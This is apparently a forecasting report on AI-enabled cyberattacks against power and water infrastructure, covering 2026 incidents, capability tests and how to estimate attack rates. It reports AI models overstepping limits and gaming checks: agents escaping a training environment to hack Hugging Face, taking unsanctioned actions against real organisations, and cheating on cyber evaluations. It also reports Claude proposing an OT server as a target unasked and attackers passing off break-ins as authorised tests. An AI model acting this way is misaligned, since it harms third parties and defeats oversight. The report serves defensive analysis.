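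Attackers also hold back because they usually lose their access when they use it, since the victim finds the intruder and closes the way in. A government planning for war would therefore rather wait. In two cases, attackers used existing access during a conflict. Sandworm had been inside a Ukrainian power company for about four months when it caused an outage on a day of mass missile strikes in October 2022. Dragos reports that PYROXENE, a group with links to Iran, quickly used existing access to launch destructive attacks on Israeli targets during the fighting of June 2025.

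But access doesn't last indefinitely. WaterISAC's *CISA and FBI Release Joint Statement as Volt Typhoon’s Botnet Resurfaces* reports that Volt Typhoon had to rebuild its network of hijacked devices after the FBI disrupted it in January 2024. A government that wants to maintain the option of attacking has to keep breaking in, so continuing intrusions don't by themselves mean an attack is near.

Deterrence and saving access for a crisis would both lead to few disruptive attacks in peacetime, but they predict different behaviour once a crisis starts. A deterred government would keep holding back, whereas one that had saved its access so that it could slow a mobilisation would have to use it early, perhaps before any shooting. The United States and China have not had such a crisis since investigators discovered Volt Typhoon, so we cannot tell from the record which explanation matters more for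 China.

### Speed, intensity and control

Attackers may also hold back because it is hard to cause a useful effect. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer made this case in 2021. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that hacking has the same weakness as older forms of covert subversion, because it depends on secretly exploiting a system that someone else designed and controls. Three things then trade off against one another:

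- **Speed** is the time from starting an operation to producing an effect.
- **Intensity** combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets.
- **Control** covers both the target system and the consequences of manipulating it.

An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. An attacker who wants a stronger effect needs wider or deeper access, which makes discovery more likely. Tighter control takes more preparation and usually means sparing some targets. Maschmeyer concludes that most operations are too slow, too weak or too unreliable to advance a government's goals.

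His evidence comes from five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What went wrong for the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Electricity distributors, 2015 | 19 months | Blackout of up to 6 hours | Staff switched to manual control |
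| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | Blackout of 75 minutes | A mistake defeated the attempt to cause lasting damage |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Data destroyed on about 500,000 computers in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Data locked at about 200 targets | Tighter control kept the effect small |

Maschmeyer credits only NotPetya with a measurable effect on the balance of power. It cut Ukraine's economic output for the year by about 0.5%, but it also led to American sanctions and criminal charges. The 2015 blackout, by contrast, cut Ukraine's electricity consumption by about 0.015% of a day's total.

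The pattern fits his theory, but five operations against one country, four of them by Sandworm, are a small sample. The preparation times for the two blackouts also overlap, since both are counted from May 2014. The 31 months for the second include the 19 for the first and add only a year. The October 2022 outage, which came after his study, is harder to reconcile with the theory because Mandiant estimates that the part aimed at the control system may have taken only two months. But without knowing how many people lost power, nobody can tell whether Sandworm traded intensity for speed.

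In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has worked on cyber policy in the White House, accepts the trade-offs but disputes how much they limit attackers. He would add secrecy as a fourth variable, because some attackers care much less than others about getting caught. He also objects to judging operations one at a time, since a single operation can reach thousands of organisations that use the same product, and many small attacks can add up. His most important objection for forecasters is that states may have caused little damage because they were not yet "willing to play for higher stakes". If so, evidence from calmer years would be little help in predicting what a desperate government would do.

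Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replies that the constraints come from the method, so they apply no matter how much risk the attacker accepts. He agrees that one operation can reach a vast number of targets, but argues that the attacker's control shrinks as the number grows. He regards secrecy as a precondition for hacking and sees no need to add it as another variable. Healey expects insecure connected devices and AI to favour attackers, while Maschmeyer expects the trade-offs to remain despite both.

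Much of this debate is about whether cyberattacks help governments achieve their goals, not how often they happen. Maschmeyer rates the strategic value of both Ukrainian blackouts as negligible, yet both are class 3 events, and Sandworm attacked the grid again in 2022. Poor results would make attacks rare only if attackers learned from them and gave up. Maschmeyer's argument is more useful for forecasting severity than frequency, because it explains why even skilled attackers have caused only short outages.

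Maschmeyer's theory also includes an exception relevant to Volt Typhoon. He expects cyber operations to be most worthwhile in two situations, one of which is a contest between nuclear-armed rivals who expect to fight eventually. For such rivals, open force is so dangerous that even an unreliable covert attack may be worth trying, especially for the side that thinks it is losing. He names the United States and China as the main example.

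### Missiles, drones and ransom payments

A country at war can often destroy a substation more reliably with a missile or a drone than with a cyberattack. In his reply to Healey, Maschmeyer points out that a weapon's destructive power is known in advance and does not depend on keeping the attack secret. If more reliable weapons explain why such cyberattacks are rare, hackers should be most useful where a government can't or won't send missiles.

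Most of the cases fit the explanation that states use cyberattacks where physical attacks are too risky or out of reach. Russia relies on bombardment to cut power in Ukraine, but a missile strike on a Polish heating plant could start a war with NATO, and hacking one was less dangerous. Iran cannot easily bomb targets in Minnesota, but it can reach them with cyberattacks. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* argues that such attacks let Iran reach into the American homeland, though its main leverage in the war is its hold over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The explanation has limits, because Russia used both missiles and hackers on the same day in October 2022. A government that already employs hackers may see little reason not to use them alongside missiles.

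Criminals have different reasons for restraint. A ransomware gang makes money by offering to end a disruption, so it may want to stop a factory, but it gains nothing from wrecking a turbine because it can't offer to undo the damage for a ransom. Too much disruption also hurts its business by drawing a government response. After the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, President Biden raised ransomware with President Putin at a summit, and American agencies introduced security rules for pipelines.

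Criminals' preference for payment explains why they rarely cause lasting physical damage. It does not explain a low number of stoppages, because criminals cause most of them. It also does little to prevent accidental disruption. DarkSide caused fuel shortages without touching Colonial's pipeline controls. Dragos counted 119 ransomware groups attacking industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 in 2024, and any of them could misjudge which operations depend on a victim's office computers.

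### A chain of four factors

The explanations are easier to compare if the forecaster breaks the annual rate of attacks with physical effects into four factors:

rate = capable actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of reaching OT × chance of a physical effect

An attempt here means an operation intended to cause an immediate effect, so pre-positioning alone does not count. The last factor is the chance of an effect once the attacker has reached operational technology (OT). Ransomware requires a separate version of the chain, in which the attacker must disable something the plant depends on, whether or not it is part of OT.

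| Factor | What holds it down | What the record reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | The difficulty of learning to manipulate a process | Dragos tracks 26 groups that threaten OT, of which 11 were active in 2025, but few have caused physical effects |
| Attempts per actor | Deterrence, saving access, cheaper weapons and slow preparation | Very low in peacetime, and capable of rising within weeks |
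| Chance of reaching OT | Separation of networks and competent defence | High where owners leave controllers open to the internet, poorly known elsewhere |
| Chance of a physical effect | Difficulty of control, safety systems and manual operation | Fairly high in known attacks on power grids, though the effects were brief |

The third factor is hard to measure because many victims keep too few records. After an intrusion at an American utility in May 2025, for example, investigators could not tell whether the attackers had moved towards its OT.

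Known attacks on electricity supplies by Russian state hackers give a rough estimate of the fourth, the success rate. Of five attacks, one in 2015, one in 2016, two in 2022 and one in Poland in 2025, three caused confirmed blackouts. The true success rate is probably lower, since failed attacks are less likely to become public. Even so, five attempts in eleven years is a small number for the country with the most experience of such attacks. For Russia, at least, blackouts seem to have been rare more because it made few attempts than because its attempts failed. Difficulty may partly explain why it made so few, since a team that needs a year or more to prepare each attack cannot make many.

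The overall rate of physically disruptive attacks is not enough to predict how a war would change it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten capable actors and each attempt has a 50% chance of reaching OT. In one version, each actor makes 0.2 attempts a year, with a 30% chance of a physical effect once inside. In another, each makes two attempts a year, with a 3% chance. Both give 0.3 events a year, or a 26% chance of at least one. If a wider war then led every actor to make four attempts a year, the first version would produce six events a year and the second only 0.6. Forecasters can tell the two apart only with evidence of failed attempts and unused access.

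Multiplying the average attempt rate by the average success rate can also mislead, because the most skilled actors may be the most cautious. Suppose five cautious actors each make one attempt every 50 years and succeed 80% of the time, while five reckless ones each make one attempt a year and succeed 5% of the time. Together they cause 0.33 events a year. Multiplying the averages, 0.51 attempts a year and a 42.5% success rate, gives about 0.22 events per actor, or 2.2 a year for all ten, which is more than six times the actual rate. Calculating each group's rate separately and then adding them is safer.

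### What does a long quiet period prove?

Years without an attack are weak evidence about capability if a capable attacker would have held back anyway. Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses equally likely: a government cannot disrupt a foreign grid, or it can but would normally do so only in wartime. Over ten years of peace, the absence of an attack is certain under the first hypothesis and, to use an invented figure, 90% likely under the second. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the probability that the government lacks the ability rises only from 50% to 53%.

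A year without an attack would be more informative during a war than in peacetime. If a capable government had an 80% chance of attacking in a given war year, the absence of an attack would raise the probability that the government lacks the capability from 50% to 83%. Forecasters should therefore give most weight to quiet periods in which the attacker had a strong reason to act.

A reasonable inference about an attacker can soon prove wrong, as happened with Sandworm. When Maschmeyer's article appeared in autumn 2021, the group's last recorded activity in Ukraine was three years old, and he concluded that it had given up disruption there for espionage. He also doubted that the 2016 attack had been a rehearsal, partly because the group had not used those tools again. Russia launched its full-scale invasion a few months later, and by April 2022 Sandworm was attacking substations with a new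 version of the 2016 software.

Detection, like war, can end attackers' restraint. In 2021, Chinese hackers were quietly spying through flaws in Microsoft's email servers. After a security company detected them, they expanded the operation to many more victims, as Maschmeyer recounts. Healey puts the total at more than 30,000 servers. These hackers were stealing information, not sabotaging machinery, but saboteurs who think they are about to lose their access could have the same incentive to act while they still can. A successful hunt for intruders lowers the long-term risk, but it might briefly raise the chance of an attack if the intruders learn of it before it is finished.

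Restraint can also end in many places at once, because a single order could lead a group to attack every utility it still has access to. A forecaster should publish the probability of disruption in a specified crisis separately from the probability of that crisis, because the latter can change overnight.

### The turn to disruption in 2026

The campaign against American water systems is a rare test of these ideas. CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* traces Iranian intrusions back to 2013, when hackers reached the systems of a small dam outside New York City with little effect on its operations. In the 2023 campaign, attackers mostly displayed hostile messages. If none of those earlier intrusions counts as a physical effect, the formula for a record of 13 years without an event would have put the probability of one in 2026 at about 4%. But Iranian-affiliated attackers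 were disrupting American controllers within weeks of the start of the war.

The targets had been vulnerable all along. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) quotes Joshua Corman, a public safety expert, as saying that American water had long been prey, but "we just didn't have predators with an appetite for water". Of the factors in the chain, attempts per actor changed most. Iranian capability also grew, as the group spent about 18 months preparing to work with more kinds of equipment, but the start of the war explains the timing much better.

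CSIS describes the July attacks as opportunistic disruption by actors who had already been pre-positioning, with access dating back to January 2025. This only loosely fits the idea that attackers save access for later, because the group prepared mostly on rented servers and its victims included towns with no obvious military value. One was Braham, Minnesota, which has about 1,700 people. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that a pump at the town's treatment plant stopped and that workers ran it manually to restore the flow within a couple of hours.

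Analysts disagree about what Iran intended. CSIS argues that the campaign was meant to frighten Americans and was not an escalation of the war. *Iranian Cyber Sabotage Is Targeting US Water Systems* (2026), from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, concludes that the attackers designed the campaign for physical sabotage. The two readings are compatible, because stopping a town's pump can also frighten people. The mild results favour CSIS's reading of the July attacks, but the tampering with safety limits that US agencies reported earlier that month suggests that at least some of the attackers were prepared to risk serious harm.

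CSIS also doubts that Iran's leaders ordered the attacks. American strikes had killed senior figures and damaged communications, and middle-ranking operators may have acted on their own. If so, weakening a government can give more people the power to end its restraint, and a forecast based only on the leaders' intentions would not account for them.

The campaign partly supports both sides of the trilemma debate. Healey was right that geopolitics could quickly change how much risk a state would take, and that shared equipment could expose many victims together. Lee told McLaughlin that he could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once. But the effects on each target were limited, as Maschmeyer would expect, and the water companies generally recovered quickly.

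Those mild effects are a poor guide to what Volt Typhoon could do. The Iranian campaign mostly hit whatever systems were exposed, while the Chinese group chooses strategically important targets and has studied how to stop their processes. Its access might fail when needed, and operators might restore service manually, but a forecast for a war over Taiwan should allow for more severe disruption than the attacks on Minnesota's waterworks caused.

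## What has AI done in tests, and what has it done in real attacks?

AI models have broken into simulated industrial networks and moved real machinery in a laboratory. In real intrusions, attackers have used AI to write tools, steal data and look for industrial controllers, but nobody has shown that any attack with a physical effect depended on AI. This gap is partly because the tests mostly gave the models a head start and had no defenders working against them.

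### Planning an attack

Frenos, a company that sells security testing for industrial networks, measured whether AI can plan an attack. Its researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to write a complete attack plan, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). The researchers gave the model an objective and information about possible targets, and the model had to put together the steps to reach the objective.

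In Frenos's tests, three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos considered at the frontier of AI capability, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, the best foreign one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%.

If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made about 252, and chance alone would rarely move a score by more than six percentage points. The gaps between models are therefore real on this test. Puzzlingly, a freely available foreign model outscored three that Frenos placed at the frontier, and outsiders can't investigate why because Frenos did not name the models. Some models may have scored lower because they refused to help with an attack. A refusal protects less than a lack of skill does, because an attacker can often rephrase the request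 or switch to another model.

The models only had to write plans, so the 90% figure is not the chance that an attack would work. They didn't have to get into a network, stay hidden or cope with a pump that doesn't behave as its manual describes. The researchers also gave them information about the target, and so did much of the espionage that Assante and Lee describe as the first stage of an attack. But Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas said that the software guiding the models was relatively simple, and that better software could have raised the scores. Frenos has a commercial interest in alarming results. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want the models' names and the scoring rules.

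### Adapting an attack to a real controller

In September 2026 the security company Forescout published a test on a physical PLC. Its researchers had already written an attack that let them run their own code on one PLC model. They asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to adapt the attack to a similar PLC from the same manufacturer. They gave Claude the original attack, a copy of the second PLC's software and a physical PLC to test on.

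Claude needed a lot of help. It first pointed to a different flaw from the one the researchers wanted, and a later session produced an attack that didn't work. It then crashed the controller, but getting the controller to run chosen code took much longer. The researchers switched to a stronger version of Claude, told it where the flaw was, and helped it analyse the software when it got stuck. The final stage took eight and a half hours of working time over several days and cost $535.74 in fees. Once the controller was running the new code, Claude wrote two working variants within 12 minutes.

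The researchers then asked Claude to turn the attack into a program for controlling the device remotely. While testing one version, Claude overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory and ruined it. An attacker who made the same mistake in a working plant could accidentally stop a process, so Assante and Lee's warning about clumsy intruders applies to AI too.

One success on one device is too little to estimate a useful success rate from. Forescout also concedes that the same researcher could arguably have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and kept the controller working. It expects most attackers to prefer easier methods for now. But the result probably understates what was possible by September, because the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, and much stronger models came out in April.

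### Simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks built to be attacked. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them, one requiring a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models did better the more computing power AISI let them use, with no sign of levelling off.

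AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the industrial range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The same version finished the corporate range, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, in six of ten attempts. In both ranges, the model started with access to the network, and nobody was defending the network.

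AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag also applied to Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, open models would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. Cost is unlikely to stop an attacker, since AISI put one full attempt on a range at roughly $85 with a leading closed model and $46 with the best open one.

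AISI's ranges had no active defenders or security software at that time, and models weren't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Passing a test by exploiting a flaw in it doesn't show that a model can carry out the attack. The Cooling Tower successes may still be valid, but someone has to read the record of each attempt before counting it.

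AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), Zero Energy simulates a hardened company network, and its designers planted no route for the attacker to find. This makes it much harder to argue that the models were just following a trail, as they could in the earlier ranges, which contained weaknesses arranged in a sequence. But because Zero Energy simulates a company network, the result is stronger evidence about the IT route to a shutdown than about manipulating a physical process.

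### Real equipment in a laboratory

In the test closest to a real attack, Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, had AI models attack real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, navigating unfamiliar systems and changing their approach when blocked. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) also reports that the models manipulated physical equipment.

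If each scenario was attempted only once, eight successes out of eight are strong evidence that the model has the ability, but they give only a loose estimate of how reliable it is. A model with a true success rate of 69% would succeed in all eight about one time in 20.

The 16 minutes in Daws's title is how long a model took to get from a foothold at the edge of the network to the industrial controls. This isn't comparable to the six months or more that Sandworm spent inside Ukrainian electricity companies before the 2015 blackout, because Sandworm also had to find its way in, learn how real substations worked and stay hidden until the chosen day. Booz Allen's result suggests that AI can greatly shorten one part of that process.

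| Test | Help given to the model | Result | Real equipment | Live defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frenos, attack plans | Information about the target | About 90% for three models, 5.2% to 36.2% for the other published scores | No | No |
| Forescout, adapting an attack | A working attack on a similar controller, and expert guidance | One success, then a ruined controller | Yes | No |
| AISI, Cooling Tower | Access to the network | 3 of 10 attempts | No | No |
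| AISI, Zero Energy | No planted route | Two models broke in | No | Unclear |
| Booz Allen, eight scenarios | A foothold at the network's edge | Every objective met | Yes | Unclear |

None of these tests clearly had defenders actively trying to remove the model from the network. A large grid operator has staff watching its network, so an undefended range represents it poorly. A small waterworks may have nobody watching, in which case an undefended range is fairly realistic until a pump stops and someone goes to check it.

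### Monterrey

The most detailed public example of AI in a real attack on infrastructure is a January 2026 intrusion at the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker was also breaking into several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security, which discovered the campaign, asked Dragos to assess the danger to the utility's operational technology (OT). Dragos's report is dated 6 May, according to the news site Claw Times.

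SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* summarises Dragos's findings. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion, write tools and solve problems, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process stolen data. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program and kept revising it as the attacker reported back. Dragos considered the program neither sophisticated nor novel, because it relied on publicly known techniques. But Claude took hours to do what would normally have taken days or weeks.

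While exploring the utility's internal network, Claude found a server used for managing industrial equipment, though the attacker had not asked it to look for operational technology. Claude judged the server valuable because of its connection to critical infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target. It then read the vendor's documentation and directed two rounds of automated password guessing. Every guess failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached a control system.

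The intrusion was AI-executed, because AI did much of the work. Nobody knows whether it was also AI-dependent, because the attacker has not been identified and may have had the skill to do it without AI. The failed attempt on the OT server in Monterrey is more likely to have depended on AI than the intrusion as a whole, because a thief looking for government data might have ignored the server or not recognised it. If such cases become common, AI could lead to more attempts on OT by people who had no plan to disrupt anything.

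Dragos added that attackers on industrial systems could not currently use AI to carry out attacks on its own. The firm wrote this in the spring, before the more autonomous intrusions of July came to light.

### The scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

On 19 August the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in advisory AA26-231A about AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens controllers in the United States. The attackers found controllers exposed to the internet, used known weaknesses or default passwords, and disguised their scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The scripts also relied on a free software library that could already read from and write to these controllers. Most of what the attackers needed therefore existed before AI did, and they used AI to combine it quickly and keep revising the result.

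The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools. This is plausible and fits the Monterrey findings. But the advisory doesn't state how much time or skill is needed without AI, and its technical section doesn't explain how the agencies recognised the scripts as AI-written. They may have classified evidence for both claims.

The activity is AI-assisted because AI's known role was to help prepare the tools. The attackers read data from some controllers and also wrote data to them. Writing data to a controller can change a physical process, so this class 1 activity may be close to a class 2 event. The agencies think the attackers were testing their methods and preparing for later disruption.

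Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, thinks reconnaissance is the hard part of an operation. He says the advisory describes the first half, and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*).

The security firm Kaspersky's review of about forty industrial attacks from the second quarter of 2026 points the other way. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) concludes from the review that the few attacks that reached machinery differed mainly in whether the attacker understood it well enough to break it. In one case, an intruder at an Israeli food producer changed valve settings in a refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. AI has no known role in the attack, which is class 3 if the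 compressors count as major equipment.

Proctor and Kaspersky can both be right, because they are describing different effects. An attacker who knows almost nothing about water treatment can still lock operators out and stop a pump, as happened in several American towns in July. But destroying a compressor takes knowledge of how the system behaves, and it is still unclear whether AI now supplies that knowledge. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, believes that it does, and that attackers less capable than the top states will benefit. Booz Allen's test supports him on moving unfamiliar equipment, but it is weaker evidence that a model could work out how to wreck a particular plant.

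### Did AI agents break into energy companies?

Hultquist's remarks appear in CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the summer's hacking conferences. The report also states that attackers using open-source AI agents broke into at least seven energy companies in early July. Several other outlets published similar claims. If true, this would be the most serious known use of AI agents against the energy sector, so it matters where the claims came from.

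Reports of a fully autonomous AI cyberattack on a government all rely on research that Dream, an Israeli security firm, published on 12 August. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that Dream found the attackers' entire workspace, an archive of roughly 1,400 files. The files document 12 waves of attack over about four days, with up to eight AI agents working at once on different targets or methods. Dream says the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took control of 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

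The government attacked was Taiwan's. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that the Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August without blaming any state. According to Codekeeper's *Taiwan Hit by AI-Assisted Cyber-Attack Targeting Government Agencies*, the ministry says the attack on government agencies began on 20 July, about two weeks later than Dream's dates. The ministry may be counting from a later stage of the attack, or the two accounts may describe partly different activity.

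The evidence about the energy companies is much weaker. SecurityBrief Asia writes that the operation "moved into" at least seven of them. Exploring ChatGPT, a newsletter that cites the same research, writes only that the system expanded its reconnaissance toward them, which could mean no more than scanning a company's public website. These outlets all rely on Dream, so they can't confirm one another, and the ministry's statement concerns government agencies. The breach of Taiwanese government systems should therefore count as confirmed and the breach of energy companies as unverified. No public evidence shows that the agents reached OT at any of the companies.

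Commentators also disagree about how autonomous the attack was. Dream's chief strategy officer said no earlier attack on a government had been as autonomous. Cris Thomas of the software security company Semgrep pointed out that a person still chose the target and set the objective. Both descriptions fit an AI-executed attack. Some experts suspect the operator was based in China, but nobody has confirmed this. An experienced state group could probably have broken into the same offices without AI, perhaps more slowly or with more people.

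In November Acronis' *BOSSAI* described a smaller operation of the same kind, in which one person used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries. The targets included Taiwan's emergency services. The case interests forecasters mainly because one operator who can keep 12 agents running may be able to pursue more victims in a week than a small team could before.

In at least two other incidents, no person had ordered an attack. According to CBINEWS, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to complete a safety evaluation. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Neither incident has a known connection to a power or water company. Both belong under the separate forecast question about undirected agents, but they show that an agent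 can reach real targets from inside a test.

### Did AI help the attackers of American water systems?

The 2026 campaign against American water systems is the obvious candidate for an AI-enabled attack with a physical effect, because some victims lost pressure or had flooding. The best evidence that its attackers used AI is indirect. The Siemens advisory, published three weeks after the July wave, describes attacks on exposed controllers in several sectors, including water. Greig notes that federal agencies said in July that hackers affiliated with Iran were targeting Siemens controllers and other brands. If the same people carried out both sets of attacks, a group that disrupted waterworks was also writing scripts with AI. But the advisory names no group, and many kinds of attackers target controllers exposed to the internet.

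A second hint is how quickly CyberAv3ngers, the main suspect, prepared for new kinds of equipment in the spring. AI could have made that easier, but so could the commercial engineering software on the group's servers, which is designed for this purpose.

CBINEWS reported on 17 August that there was no evidence of AI in the water attacks. Most victims were small community systems whose controllers were open to the internet with default or weak passwords. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, told reporters that the attackers had used flaws that people had known about for years and never fixed. This coverage came two days before the agencies published their advisory, so it can't settle whether the two campaigns were connected, but it does show that some of the break-ins required little skill. CyberAv3ngers used an equally simple method in its 2023 campaign, when AI models were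 far weaker at hacking.

The lack of public evidence that the attackers used AI is only weak evidence that they didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster starts out 60% confident that the attackers used AI somewhere in their preparations. If they did, there is a 70% chance that no evidence of it would be public by now, and if they didn't, there would certainly be none. The lack of evidence then lowers the forecaster's confidence only to 51%.

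AI may well have assisted the water campaign, but this is unproven. The campaign probably did not depend on AI, since the group could already do most of what the attacks required.

### What can scripts and logs prove?

Investigators usually learn about an attacker's use of AI from code or from records of the attacker's conversations with a model. Code is the weaker evidence. Its comments, structure and names can suggest that AI wrote it, but an attacker can remove these signs or fake them.

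Proof that AI wrote a script is only weak evidence that the attacker needed AI, since capable attackers also use it to save time. If, to use invented numbers, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an attacker could not have managed without AI, and thinks 80% of capable attackers would have used it anyway, then finding AI-written code has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, because an attacker who needs AI is certain to leave such code. The probability that the attacker needed AI rises from 20% to about 24%. As AI use becomes universal, the ratio approaches 1, and AI-written code stops being evidence that the attacker needed AI.

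Forescout's experiment is a good example because its whole history is known. Claude wrote much of the final attack code, but the researcher using it had the expertise to do the work alone. An investigator who recovered the code might have concluded that AI had made the attack possible.

Conversation logs are far more informative than code alone because they show which steps a person ordered, which ones the model proposed and how often the person had to correct it. Code alone could hardly support the claim that Claude picked out the OT server in Monterrey without being asked. According to Claw Times, Dragos examined more than 350 items in that case, most of them AI-generated scripts. In a separate case, the security firm OpenAnalysis recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server used in attacks on at least 14 companies. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World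 Exploitation* reports that the sessions show the attacker telling the AI that real break-ins were authorised security tests.

Logs are also limited as evidence because they record what an agent tried and what it reported, and agents sometimes report successes that didn't happen. PCrisk's *AI Agents Are Now Running Cyberattacks Unsupervised* describes logs in which an agent explored a server at Thailand's finance ministry without waiting for a person to approve each step. One task was to search a directory that listed personnel records. The security firm Hunt.io found no evidence that the records had left the network, and the ministry had not confirmed a breach. The reported intrusions at Taiwanese energy companies have the same weakness, since the attackers' files can show what the agents were targeting, but confirming that they got in requires evidence from the companies.

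The logs that investigators find are also a biased sample. They tend to come from attackers who left a server unprotected, and these attackers are probably less skilled than average. Careful state groups will be under-represented, so attackers in general may rely on AI less than the published cases suggest.

AI companies can fill some of these gaps by checking the accounts that attackers used. They can't do this for open-weight models running on an attacker's own computers. If attackers move to open models as those models improve, the share of AI use that anyone can document may fall while actual use rises.

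The best evidence that an attack depended on AI would be logs in which the attacker asks beginner's questions and can't fix an error unaided, or a record of the same people failing at similar attacks before they had AI. A controlled experiment could measure AI's effect more directly by giving the same task to two groups of equally skilled people and letting only one group use AI. Forescout's study couldn't measure this effect because it had one researcher and no comparison.

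### How do the real cases rank?

The table classifies each real case in which a person directed the attack, using the three levels of AI-enabled attack and the severity classes. "Below 1" means there is no evidence that the attackers got into OT.

| Case | Level of AI-enabled attack | Did it depend on AI? | Severity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | AI-executed | Unknown, though the attempt on OT may have | Below 1 |
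| Siemens controllers in the US, reported August 2026 | AI-assisted | Unknown | 1 where the attackers got in |
| Taiwanese government, July 2026 | AI-executed | Unknown | Below 1 |
| Taiwanese energy companies, July 2026 | AI-executed, if the breaches happened | Unknown | Below 1 |
| Taiwan's emergency services and others, reported November 2026 | AI-executed, according to Acronis | Unknown | Below 1 |
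| At least 14 companies, investigated by OpenAnalysis | AI-executed | Unknown | Below 1 |
| Thai finance ministry, reported July 2026 | AI-executed, if the logs are accurate | Unknown | Below 1 |
| US water systems, March–July 2026 | Possibly AI-assisted, unproven | Unlikely | 2, possibly 3 |
| Israeli food producer, second quarter of 2026 | No known AI role | No evidence | 3 if the compressors count as major equipment |

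As of early December 2026, no event of class 2 or above is publicly known to have been AI-dependent. AI's role is well documented only in cases with no known physical effect, and it is unproven in the two cases that had one. This doesn't rule out that AI has caused physical disruption, because dependence is hard to prove even with full logs and the public record of physical effects is incomplete.

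## How far should AI change the forecast?

AI should raise a forecast only to the extent that a lack of skill or labour was holding attackers back. It probably justifies a modest increase on the 18% annual base rate for blackouts caused through grid controls. AI might at least double the rate of attacks on small utilities with equipment open to the internet. Both adjustments rest heavily on judgement, because no attack with a physical effect is known to have depended on AI.

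### Uplift, factor by factor

AI could raise all four factors in the annual rate (the number of capable actors, attempts per actor, the chance of reaching OT and the chance of a physical effect), but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The best controlled evidence on the number of capable actors comes from a randomised trial that the research institute RAND ran for AISI, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 157 people hacking challenges and let half of them use AI. AI raised the share of novices who finished the easiest complete attack by 18 percentage points, and the share of people with technical training who did so by 5 points. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.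 Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helps beginners start an attack more than it helps them finish one.

The trial finished in January 2026 and used models from 2025, so it probably understates what a novice can do now. Its challenges covered ordinary networks and software, not industrial equipment. The trial gives moderate support for forecasting more low-skilled attackers, but almost no support for forecasting more people who could black out a city.

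AI could plausibly lead to more attempts where attackers are short of labour, as the Monterrey intrusion and the lone operator with 12 agents suggest. A gang or activist group with more targets than staff can use the time AI saves to carry out more attacks, but a government that attacks only in wartime has little use for that time.

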